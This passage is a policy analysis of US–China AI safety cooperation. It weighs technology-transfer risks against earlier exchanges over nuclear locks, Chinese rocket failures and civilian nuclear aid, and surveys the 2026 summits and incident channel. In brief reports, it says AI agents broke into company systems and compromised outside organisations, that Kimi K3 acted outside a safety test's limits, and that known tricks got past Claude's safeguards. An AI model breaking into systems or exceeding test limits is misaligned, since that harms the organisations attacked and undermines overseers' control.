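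Bucknall and colleagues would welcome all of this, since RAND's subjects largely match their "protocols", the only area where they rate every risk as minimal. Unlike RAND, they also find some technical research suitable, above all research on verification. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND, so the two institutions are not neatly divided on this.

RAND's commentary discusses human ratings, hacking tests and interpretability, all of which concern how a model works or what it can do. These examples do not show that verification research is dangerous, since measuring how much compute a data centre uses does not involve either. RAND's caution applies more strongly to checks built into chips, because the people designing those checks may need to know the hardware well.

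A ban on technical subjects would at least be simple to follow. An official can easily tell when a meeting has turned to engineering, but may not notice when a discussion of measuring compute drifts into how to keep a large training run from failing. However, a ban would also weaken the talks, because officials can't set a meaningful threshold without understanding what a test measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds.

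RAND also argues that secrecy is useful even if China's skilled researchers will probably make the same discoveries soon, because a delay of even some months could matter if AI progress speeds up. This is a good reason to withhold an unpublished training method, but not to withhold work that would never make Chinese models more capable, which includes much verification research. Deciding subject by subject therefore seems better than a general ban, provided that someone present knows enough engineering to stop a conversation that drifts into subjects that should be withheld.

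### Safer systems and bolder use

Even a safety method that adds nothing to a model's capability could make a rival more dangerous by making its AI reliable enough to use. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. American officials refused to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. RAND argues that more trustworthy AI could similarly make China's armed forces stronger. It could also tempt them to use systems that are somewhat safer but still unreliable, which might start a crisis or cause an accident that spreads beyond China.

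Some safety researchers share part of this worry. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced ways to read and control concepts inside a model. It also acknowledges that this work might increase the danger, because people might worry less about models that deceive their developers, and companies or countries might then race harder.

Accidents would increase only if use grew faster than reliability. If a technique halves the chance of a serious failure on each mission, for example, the expected number of failures rises only if the armed forces more than double their use of the system. As in Stafford and colleagues' models, the danger is more likely to grow if the armed forces had held off deploying the technology, because their use would start from zero.

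Cooperation could also focus on finding faults rather than fixing them. If a test shows that a targeting system fails in fog, a commander has a reason to keep it out of service. Sharing a technique that fixes the fault would remove that reason. Governments can also directly limit how AI is used, as the American and Chinese presidents did in November 2024 when they agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

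These replies do not address the fear that China's armed forces would fight better. An American official who has that fear should refuse to share methods for making military AI reliable, even if they would prevent accidents. But the fear is no reason to choose RAND's non-technical subjects over technical ones, because RAND concedes that good risk management could have the same effect by making an organisation more confident about using AI. The strength of the objection depends mainly on what the partner will use the knowledge for, and it is much weaker for preventing biological terrorism than for improving an autonomous weapon.

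### Measuring what leaks

Researchers could measure how much a safety method adds to capability by training two copies of a model with the same data and compute, using the method on only one, and comparing the copies on general ability and safety. *Safetywashing* recommends checking whether a technique improves safety independently of scale, meaning model size and training resources. A technique passes if it makes models safer than others of equal general ability.

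Before a joint project, a government could also simulate the technology transfer at home. It would give one team of engineers everything it planned to share with China and give an equally skilled team only published material. Both would try to improve the same model within a fixed budget, and the government would compare the results on tests neither team had seen. If the first team did no better with a package of verification research, that would support Bucknall and colleagues. If it did clearly better even with packages chosen for their low risk, that would justify RAND's broader caution.

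Neither experiment would measure what engineers learn in conversation. To estimate that, researchers could check whether Chinese laboratories adopted methods discussed at joint meetings faster than similar methods that weren't discussed. Citations would help only a little. Moonshot cited OpenAI's paper because it was public, but an engineer who learned a technique over dinner would have no paper to cite.

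## What earlier technology agreements with rivals handed over

Nobody can trace a technique that one engineer describes to another in conversation, but some past exchanges between rivals left better evidence in licence files, faxes, interviews and the files of a congressional investigation. The record includes one well-documented leak, several accusations that the evidence did not support, and cases where the United States decided not to share.

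### Locks for a rival's warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a thief or a rogue officer from detonating a nuclear warhead. The first ones, which American engineers fitted in the early 1960s, were simple electromechanical switches. Later designs disable the weapon after a few wrong codes and are built deep inside the warhead, where they are hard to bypass.

Locks that prevent unauthorised launches of a country's nuclear weapons also protect its enemies, whose cities such a launch could hit. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four American decisions about sharing this kind of technology.

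| Partner | Years | Technology | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Yes, mainly as an idea |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | No |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Yes |

To build its own locks, the Soviet Union needed little more than the idea of putting a combination lock on a nuclear bomb. John McNaughton, general counsel of the US Defense Department, described the American locks in a public speech in December 1962. The strategist Thomas Schelling later said that anyone who had the concept could grasp the mechanics "within minutes", even at the age of twelve. Sharing the idea also revealed nothing about how American bombs worked.

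A complex lock is harder to share because its design depends on how the warhead fires. An American adviser would have to draw on experience with American warheads, and the recipient would have to describe its own warheads. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, so drawings are not enough. Scientists from the two countries have to know each other well enough to discuss a problem without either side revealing its designs.

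American and Chinese scientists did not have that kind of relationship. According to Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos scientist who often visited China's nuclear sites, Chinese scientists asked for help with older locks in the early 1990s, but the United States never gave it. Officials were unsure how to explain newer locks without revealing too much about American weapons. Clyde Layne, chief scientist at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, found that Chinese colleagues had confused permissive action links with a different technique.

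Pakistan feared that an American lock would contain a hidden backdoor. The lock controls whether the weapon can fire, so a backdoor could let the supplier disable the whole arsenal in a crisis. Pakistan could not easily rule this out, and letting American engineers fit the lock would have meant showing them the warhead. RAND blames the failures with China and Pakistan partly on a lack of earlier contact between experts, since other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

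Russian and American weapons scientists already knew each other from joint inspection experiments late in the Cold War. Under an agreement of December 1994, they worked on securing Russian warheads, including an automated system that tracked the warheads' location and condition. The Americans could often tell the Russians that an approach would fail without revealing what American laboratories had done instead. The Russians built the system themselves, which reduced the risk of a backdoor. But this method also transfers knowledge, because a warning from someone who has already tried an approach can save the other side years of work.

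Ding explains why sharing succeeds or fails but does not measure what else the recipients learned. Four cases also cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. In the 1990s Russia was poor and fairly cooperative, while the United States was still punishing China for the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But the cases show that officials could share an idea with a bitter enemy at little risk, and that distrust of the supplier can block a transfer as much as the supplier's own caution can.

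### Rocket failures and the Cox report

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites, under an agreement to protect American technology. Launches from the United States cost two to four times as much as Chinese ones. Three of the Chinese launches failed between 1992 and 1996, and American engineers helped find out why.

A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox later investigated what China had learned. Its *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), part of the Cox report, contains the most detailed public record of technology passing to a rival during work on accidents.

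Hughes, an American satellite maker, lost satellites launched on Chinese rockets in 1992 and 1995. Both times it blamed the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch. The House Select Committee found that Hughes showed Chinese engineers how to correct their calculations of the forces on the rocket, such as buffeting and wind shear. The State Department's 1991 export licence for the first of these satellites barred any help that might improve Chinese rockets. Hughes said a Defense Department monitor had approved each disclosure, but the monitor doubted this, and neither Hughes nor the government could produce complete records. In 1995 a Commerce Department official cleared the information without asking defence experts because he thought the fairing was part of the satellite, a mistake he later admitted.

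The third failure was more serious. In February 1996 a new type of Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by Loral, another American company, tipped over at launch and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. It destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts estimate about a hundred. Knowledge then passed to China in these steps:

1. China Great Wall, the state-owned launch company, blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the guidance unit, the part that tells the rocket which way is up.
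2. The insurance industry demanded an independent review before it would cover more launches from China.
3. A senior Loral executive, Wah Lim, led a review by engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing.
4. The reviewers saw that the proposed cause did not fit all the data sent back by the rocket. They named two other possible faults and recommended testing all three.
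5. Loral faxed their report to China in May without showing it to the US government.
6. Chinese engineers ran the tests, abandoned their first explanation and found the fault in another part of the guidance unit, one that the reviewers had named.

Loral had no licence for the review, and no government monitor attended. Lim had promised the findings by 10 May because Loral had to decide by then whether to launch its next satellite on a Chinese rocket. A Defense Department analyst learned of the fax only by reading about it in a trade newspaper.

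### What the rocket help was worth

Loral said in 1998 that its reviewers had merely agreed with the Chinese explanation and conveyed "no significant technology". The committee's account of the report and the later tests contradicts this. It is less certain whether China would have found the fault without the reviewers. *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), argues that Chinese engineers had considered the faulty part earlier and that some probably doubted the official explanation. But China began to investigate that part about ten days after the report arrived, which suggests that the reviewers at least saved it time. An American interagency review reached a similar conclusion in 1998.

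American officials disagreed about how much China's military benefited. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology updated in 2003, lists at least three classified studies that raised serious concerns about help to China's missile programme. The CIA's analysis at the time found no "proliferation concerns". Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that any transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally".

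Rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology. The CIA compared them in 11 categories and found six the same, four similar and only the warhead unique to missiles. The specific lessons were less useful for missiles. Officials agreed that Hughes's advice could improve reliability but not range or accuracy, and China's deployed missiles had no fairings. Lewis Franklin, a retired aerospace executive who wrote the Stanford chapter on missiles, thought it unlikely that China could adapt the guidance unit for a truck-carried missile, which has to withstand more vibration.

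Both sides agreed, however, that China could benefit from seeing how Western engineers investigate a failure. The 1998 review called this its greatest technical concern, because better diagnostic methods could improve every Chinese rocket and missile. Franklin also thought seeing careful analysis mattered more than the facts in the report. An engineer who has watched colleagues reject an explanation because one measurement contradicted it can apply the same standard when investigating a missile failure.

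Recipients do not always follow technical advice at once. After the 1992 failure, Chinese engineers added rivets to the fairing instead of strengthening it as Hughes suggested. One launch succeeded, and then the 1995 rocket failed in the same way as the 1992 one. After the 1996 disaster, China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. American help may have contributed, but so may China's own tighter quality control, and the launch record cannot show how much each mattered.

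Some accusations were wrong. Spratt, in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, confirms that the unlicensed investigations transferred technology to China but says a rumour about compromised American encryption was unfounded. The committee also cleared Motorola of helping China design a device for releasing two satellites from one rocket, which some feared could help China put several warheads on one missile.

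The Justice Department closed its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without prosecuting either. Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business, agreed to $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that such violations could harm national security. These penalties are good evidence that the companies broke or neglected the rules, but they do not show how much China's missiles improved.

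The help also served a safety purpose, because a more reliable rocket is less likely to fall on a village. The same reliability makes the rocket more useful to an army. A monitor could have stopped the engineers from discussing subjects outside the accident, but could not have separated the safety benefit from the military one.

### The laboratories and the accusations of spying

The Cox committee also accused China of stealing designs for advanced American nuclear warheads, and said scientific exchanges with American weapons laboratories were a channel for secrets. It had less evidence for this than for the rocket leak. The Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* found that two senior Energy Department officials had given conflicting accounts of the damage, and that the committee relied heavily on the more alarming one. According to the Arms Control Association,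 a presidential panel under former senator Warren Rudman harshly criticised security at the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, but disagreed with the Cox report.

A 1998 intelligence review concluded that nobody could determine how much China had gained from espionage, from meetings with foreign scientists, from publications and from its own research. The committee could therefore show that China had some American information, but not that a scientific exchange had supplied it.

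The Stanford critique describes the main exchange of the 1990s, which the United States proposed in 1994 to improve the security of China's nuclear materials and prepare to verify compliance with a nuclear test ban. A group from several US departments approved every topic in advance, and counterintelligence officers oversaw the work. Only two people at each of three American laboratories ran the programme. They held workshops with Chinese scientists and set up a joint demonstration of ways to guard and count nuclear material.

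Both sides held things back. China's nuclear test institute declined an experiment on detecting explosions through ground vibrations because the data might have revealed the size of its past tests. Johnston and colleagues say no discussion came close to anything that could help China's weapons programme. Their judgement is not fully independent, since Marco Di Capua, who wrote that chapter, worked on China at Lawrence Livermore, one of the three laboratories, and the volume's editor had once directed that laboratory. But the committee published no evidence of a leak from the programme, and the controls were far stricter than those on the rocket reviews.

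The accusation still ended the work. In February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became public, Chinese agencies postponed the next activities and later cancelled others. Panofsky objects in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee never weighed the losses it alleged against the benefits of scientific contact. If the programme had continued, China's nuclear materials might have been better guarded, which the United States had wanted for its own safety.

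### The science agreement of 1979

President Jimmy Carter and China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, soon after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It set general terms for cooperation between government agencies, which then arranged their own projects in fields such as health, farming and weather. In one health project, American and Chinese researchers followed about 250,000 Chinese women and found that folic acid prevented many serious birth defects of the brain and spine, a result that doctors everywhere could use.

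In 2023 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of a House committee on competition with China, led a call to let the US-China science and technology agreement expire. He and his colleagues pointed to a 2018 project in which the two countries' weather agencies launched instrument-carrying balloons, about five years before a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. They also worried about joint farming research on analysing satellite and drone images. These examples show that civilian research can have military uses, but not that China learned how to build its surveillance balloon from the weather project.

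No public study measures how much technology China gained through the 1979 US-China science and technology agreement. The agreement's effect would be hard to isolate, because universities and companies could cooperate without it and Chinese students could learn the same subjects at American universities. China's scientific rise after 1979 is therefore weak evidence of how much technology the agreement transferred.

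The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and in December the two governments renewed it for five years on narrower terms. The State Department said the agreement now covers only basic research and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The renewal also added terms on the safety of researchers and equal access to data. Washington thus excluded subjects instead of monitoring work on them more closely. This reduces the risk from official projects but has little effect on private research, where China remains the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers.

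### Civilian nuclear aid and the bomb

The agreements above are too few for statistical analysis. Political scientists have much more data on civilian nuclear aid, in which one country gives another reactors, fuel, training or similar help on the condition that the recipient does not build weapons.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the deal did not require international inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. The source of the plutonium is well established, so the evidence that the deal contributed to the test does not depend on guesses about what Indian scientists might otherwise have learned.

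In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether such cases were exceptions. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. This was true even of apparently harmless aid, such as training scientists.

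About 80 percent of the countries that began a nuclear weapons programme had received civilian nuclear aid first. The four exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such aid was available. The figure is weak evidence by itself that aid led to weapons programmes, because aid agreements were so common. If 90 of 100 countries had received aid and 15 started weapons programmes for unrelated reasons, on average 13 or 14 of those 15 would still have received aid first. Fuhrmann's comparison of countries with more and less aid is better evidence.

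Countries also choose whether to ask for aid, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries secretly want a bomb and that half of those will start a programme whether they receive aid or not. They have good reason to ask for nuclear help:

| | Received aid | Started a programme | Received no aid | Started a programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that want a bomb | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
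| Countries that do not | 24 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| All countries | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 2 (3%) |

The countries that received aid start programmes at six times the rate of the others, although aid has no effect in this example. Researchers can allow for wars, wealth and alliances, but they can't directly observe a government's secret intentions. The bias can also make aid look safer than it is, if suppliers refuse aid to the countries they most suspect.

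In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. States that received aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. This fits the idea that the knowledge most closely related to weapons is the most dangerous, but a state that already wants weapons also has the strongest reason to request this help.

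Given the agency's purpose, its aid was loosely supervised. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had together received more than $55 million of this aid between 1997 and 2007. For most proposed projects, American reviewers had seen only the title, which is not enough for an expert to judge whether a project will teach something useful for building a weapon.

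Other researchers doubt that ordinary civilian aid is the main danger. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that received "sensitive" assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that did not. Such assistance includes weapon designs, weapons-grade material and plants for making that material. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

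Miller accepts that nuclear energy programmes give a country more technical ability. But he argues that they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect, because they attract attention, and that they give the country more to lose from sanctions. South Korea, for example, planned in the 1970s to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors, and in 1976 South Korea gave up the purchase.

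Fuhrmann and Miller can both be partly right, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including small ones for research or training. Miller looks at energy programmes, whose large power stations give the supplier continuing influence because they depend on foreign fuel, parts and loans. A supplier that trains scientists cannot take back the knowledge, so Miller's argument gives little reassurance about cooperation that consists only of teaching.

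### Which features predicted a leak

| Exchange | Hands-on help | Supervision | Commercial pressure | Evidence of an unintended transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic locks, Soviet Union | Little or none | Officials chose what to disclose | None | None known |
| Warhead security, Russia | Extensive | Agreed topics | Little | None established |
| Laboratory exchange, China | Workshops and a demonstration | Every topic approved in advance | Little | None established |
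| Rocket investigations, China | Extensive | Confused or absent | Strong | Strong |
| Research reactor, India | Equipment and training | A promise without international inspections | Limited | Strong |

Hands-on work with Russia lasted for years without a known leak, but its topics were agreed in advance and no company's next sale depended on the result. The rocket investigations combined close work, poor supervision and commercial pressure, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the leak. The comparison also makes exchanges that nobody examined closely look safer. The rocket leak is well documented because an analyst happened to read a newspaper and Congress then spent months investigating.

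Monitoring did not always prevent companies from passing on sensitive information. Monitors attended the 1993 meetings between Hughes and Chinese engineers, but Hughes still passed on information about the fairing. One monitor, Lieutenant Colonel Al Coates, later said that Hughes employees cared more about successful launches than about secrecy, and that his superiors in the Pentagon had not responded to his reports of security problems. The timing of government review also matters. The State Department accused Lockheed Martin of sending ten uncensored copies of a report on a Chinese rocket motor to a partly Chinese-owned firm before the Defense Department blacked out all but five of its roughly 50 pages. The company settled for $13 million in 2000.

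The rocket cases are the closest parallel to the new American and Chinese channel for AI incidents. A US Air Force handbook warned monitors that after an accident "the chance for technology transfer is the highest", because both sides want explanations and ask technical questions. Engineers would feel the same pressure to ask and explain if an AI system were attacking computers in both countries. Officials could reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand which facts to report and by requiring a specialist to clear any technical advice. They would need an exception for emergencies in which an hour's delay could do more harm than a leak.

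AI companies have less commercial reason to help China than Hughes or Loral did. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products there and do not depend on a Chinese supplier as the satellite makers depended on cheap Chinese rockets. But AI companies would be harder to supervise than nuclear scientists, who worked under established secrecy rules with information the government controlled. Much of the sensitive knowledge about AI belongs to companies, and a government monitor may not recognise a valuable training method when an engineer mentions it.

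A rival could also use a leaked AI method much sooner than China used advice about its rockets. Chinese engineers heard Hughes's advice in 1993 and still lost a rocket to the same fault in 1995, whereas an AI developer with enough chips can try a new method within days. But AI researchers publish so much that a rival may already know the method, which was less true of rocket failures and much less true of nuclear warheads.

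The nuclear statistics apply least directly to AI because they mostly concern whether a country starts a weapons programme or builds its first bomb. China already builds advanced AI, so the relevant question is how much cooperation would speed up its progress. The Indian reactor is a fairly close parallel to shared computing. A partner that controls a reactor or a large group of chips can use it for another purpose, and a promise of peaceful use will not prevent this unless someone checks.

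## What governments have agreed on AI and what is shared under it

China learned from the rocket investigations because American and Chinese engineers worked through the failures together. What the two governments have published about their AI agreements does not provide for joint work of that kind. Allied governments share far more with each other. For example, British government scientists have tested American models before their public release.

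### Agreements between rivals before 2026

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but none agreed to report anything or admit inspectors. The most substantial result has been the series of international AI safety reports, whose advisers include experts nominated by China. These reports mainly review published research, so they spread knowledge that a determined laboratory could already find.

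On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, agreed with leading companies to work on testing models before release. Since then, governments have mostly discussed general principles with China and done the practical testing among allies.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments announced no joint project and issued separate accounts of the meeting. Each said it had explained its approach to AI risk. The Americans also said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

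Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They set up no way to verify it, and doing so would be very hard because an inspector would need to see how each country commands its nuclear forces. The agreement allows either country to use AI to detect a missile launch or advise its leader, as long as a person makes the final decision.

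### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Bessent said from the summit that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He also said the Americans would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

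If those practices included details of how American companies test and protect their models, Bessent's plan would be a deliberate technology transfer. By his reasoning, the United States can do this because it is ahead, so American support for the talks might weaken as China caught up. Chow describes a more modest outcome in Beijing, an agreement to start a new round of talks.

Those talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic consultations. It was the first only under that arrangement, because the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week.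 The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

Trade officials know little about training a model, so they are unlikely to reveal engineering secrets in talks. But they do negotiate over goods, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the Washington summit that followed. A large concession on chips would strengthen Chinese AI far more than anything an official could explain.

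Before that summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi said beside him that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement.

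The two governments then published separate statements, the American one in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text alongside the one from China's State Council. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but they differ in two details:

- The White House called these a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The State Council wrote "AI" in both places.
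- The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", the State Council "in November 2026".

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text kept the old one. Under Trump's term, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model was not superintelligent, so its failure was not an "SI incident". That argument would be harder to make under the Chinese wording.

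The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel but could matter as much in an emergency. If an escaped AI system attacked a military network, commanders would need to find out quickly whether the other country had ordered it.

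Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. This limit rules out a body with power over American companies but would still permit exchanges of technical information.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's purpose. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This went well beyond September's promise to exchange views, but it was still an expectation, and "best practices" could mean anything from a page of principles to working test software.

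After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it, and Trump did not explain what the guardrails were. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. At the talks, Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

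In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention guardrails or report that Trump accepted the proposal. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

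Xinhua also leaves out the understanding on military AI, which Bessent considered one of the trip's main achievements. He described it inconsistently in a single CNBC interview, according to Reuters. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later he said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

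Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets. The first version of the promise would forbid this because the drones make military decisions without a human, while the last would allow it because a human launched the operation. No text exists to settle which version applies.

China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since Xinhua's account is short and Xi's call for human control is compatible with all of Bessent's versions. But in February 2026 both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that some 35 governments endorsed at a conference in Spain. An understanding that one side has described only in an interview is also weaker evidence of a commitment than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published.

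### The November dialogue and the incident channel

Public sources do not confirm that the dialogue promised for November took place. Xinhua referred in September to a "next round", which suggests a meeting of officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November, two days before the presidents met. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the dialogue. The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

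EconoTimes notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the incident channel or explain what would happen after an alert. The choice of staff would affect how much technology the channel transferred. A duty officer in a foreign ministry would read out a prepared message and take down the reply. An engineer at a testing agency would be more useful in an emergency but more likely to give away technical details.

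No public document defines what should trigger an alert. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that affect national security. In November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The accidents of summer 2026 show how much depends on the definition. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several:

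| Incident | Does it affect national security? | Is it serious and does it involve the country's own models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face | Arguably, since they attacked outside companies | Yes |
| Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations | It depends on the organisations | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the limits of a safety test | Probably not, unless it reached important systems | It depends on how far it got |

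These answers are judgements, because neither government has published its own. Under the narrower definition, China might have had no duty to tell Washington about Kimi K3. The broader definition still leaves a gap for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may not know about the attack and may not consider it a Chinese incident.

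Some companies already publish more than an alert would need to contain. Hugging Face released a technical timeline of the break-in, and Anthropic published an account of its own models' attacks. Chinese engineers could read both. A brief official notice about either incident would have added little to what they knew, though it could have reached China's government days or weeks earlier.

Roytburg reports that Amodei had suggested to the United Nations Security Council in September that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing chose to start with the alert system instead, which was easier because notifying a rival requires no agreement on what either side may build. But without verification, each government has to trust the other to report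 its own failures.

### What allies give each other

In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would share information about models, run joint tests and explore exchanges of staff. Later that year the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. The work followed roughly these steps:

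1. The company gave the testers access to the model while it was still unreleased. The weights stayed on the company's side.
2. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biology, cyberattacks and software development.
3. The institutes compared methods and discussed their findings with each other and with the company.
4. They published a report that left out the most sensitive details.

The tests of Claude also covered its safeguards, and the American institute found that publicly known tricks got past them in most cases. British officials therefore learned of these weaknesses in an American product, and how to expose them, before its customers did.

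Testers later got deeper access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given British testers versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, along with unreleased versions of its safeguards. American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computers it was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A rival could have used the same access to attack OpenAI's customers or to learn how to get the best performance from a model.

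Britain and the United States agreed again in the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 to exchange staff between their AI institutes. Britain's was by then called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025 over trade disputes, including one about British food standards. Sharing among allies can therefore stop for reasons unrelated to AI or trust.

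The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a wider group that shares less, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China set up a counterpart to these institutes in 2025 but was not a member of the network. In late 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects a narrower aim. Members now concentrate on how to measure what AI can do and leave each government to decide what is safe enough.

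The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Later exercises tested how well safeguards work in different languages, and whether AI agents leak private information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. Members exchanged test questions and scoring methods, and learned how small differences in procedure can change a result. They did not need access to secret models. Chinese scientists could have downloaded Llama and taken part on the same terms, and would mainly have gained practice in running careful tests.

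Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that Chinese state media attacked, deals mainly in hardware and raw materials. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Members promise to coordinate investment in minerals, chips, energy and data centres, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries they consider a threat. The declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody the right to test a model. A partner gains a more secure place in the chip supply chain, which may do more for its AI industry than any joint safety test, but learns nothing about whether AI systems built with those chips are safe.

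On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Although an American ally proposed it, the compact would be an agreement between rivals, because the G20 includes China and Russia. It would also be the first of the rivals' AI agreements to include checks by outsiders. Burnham may have trouble persuading Washington, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

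### The agreements compared

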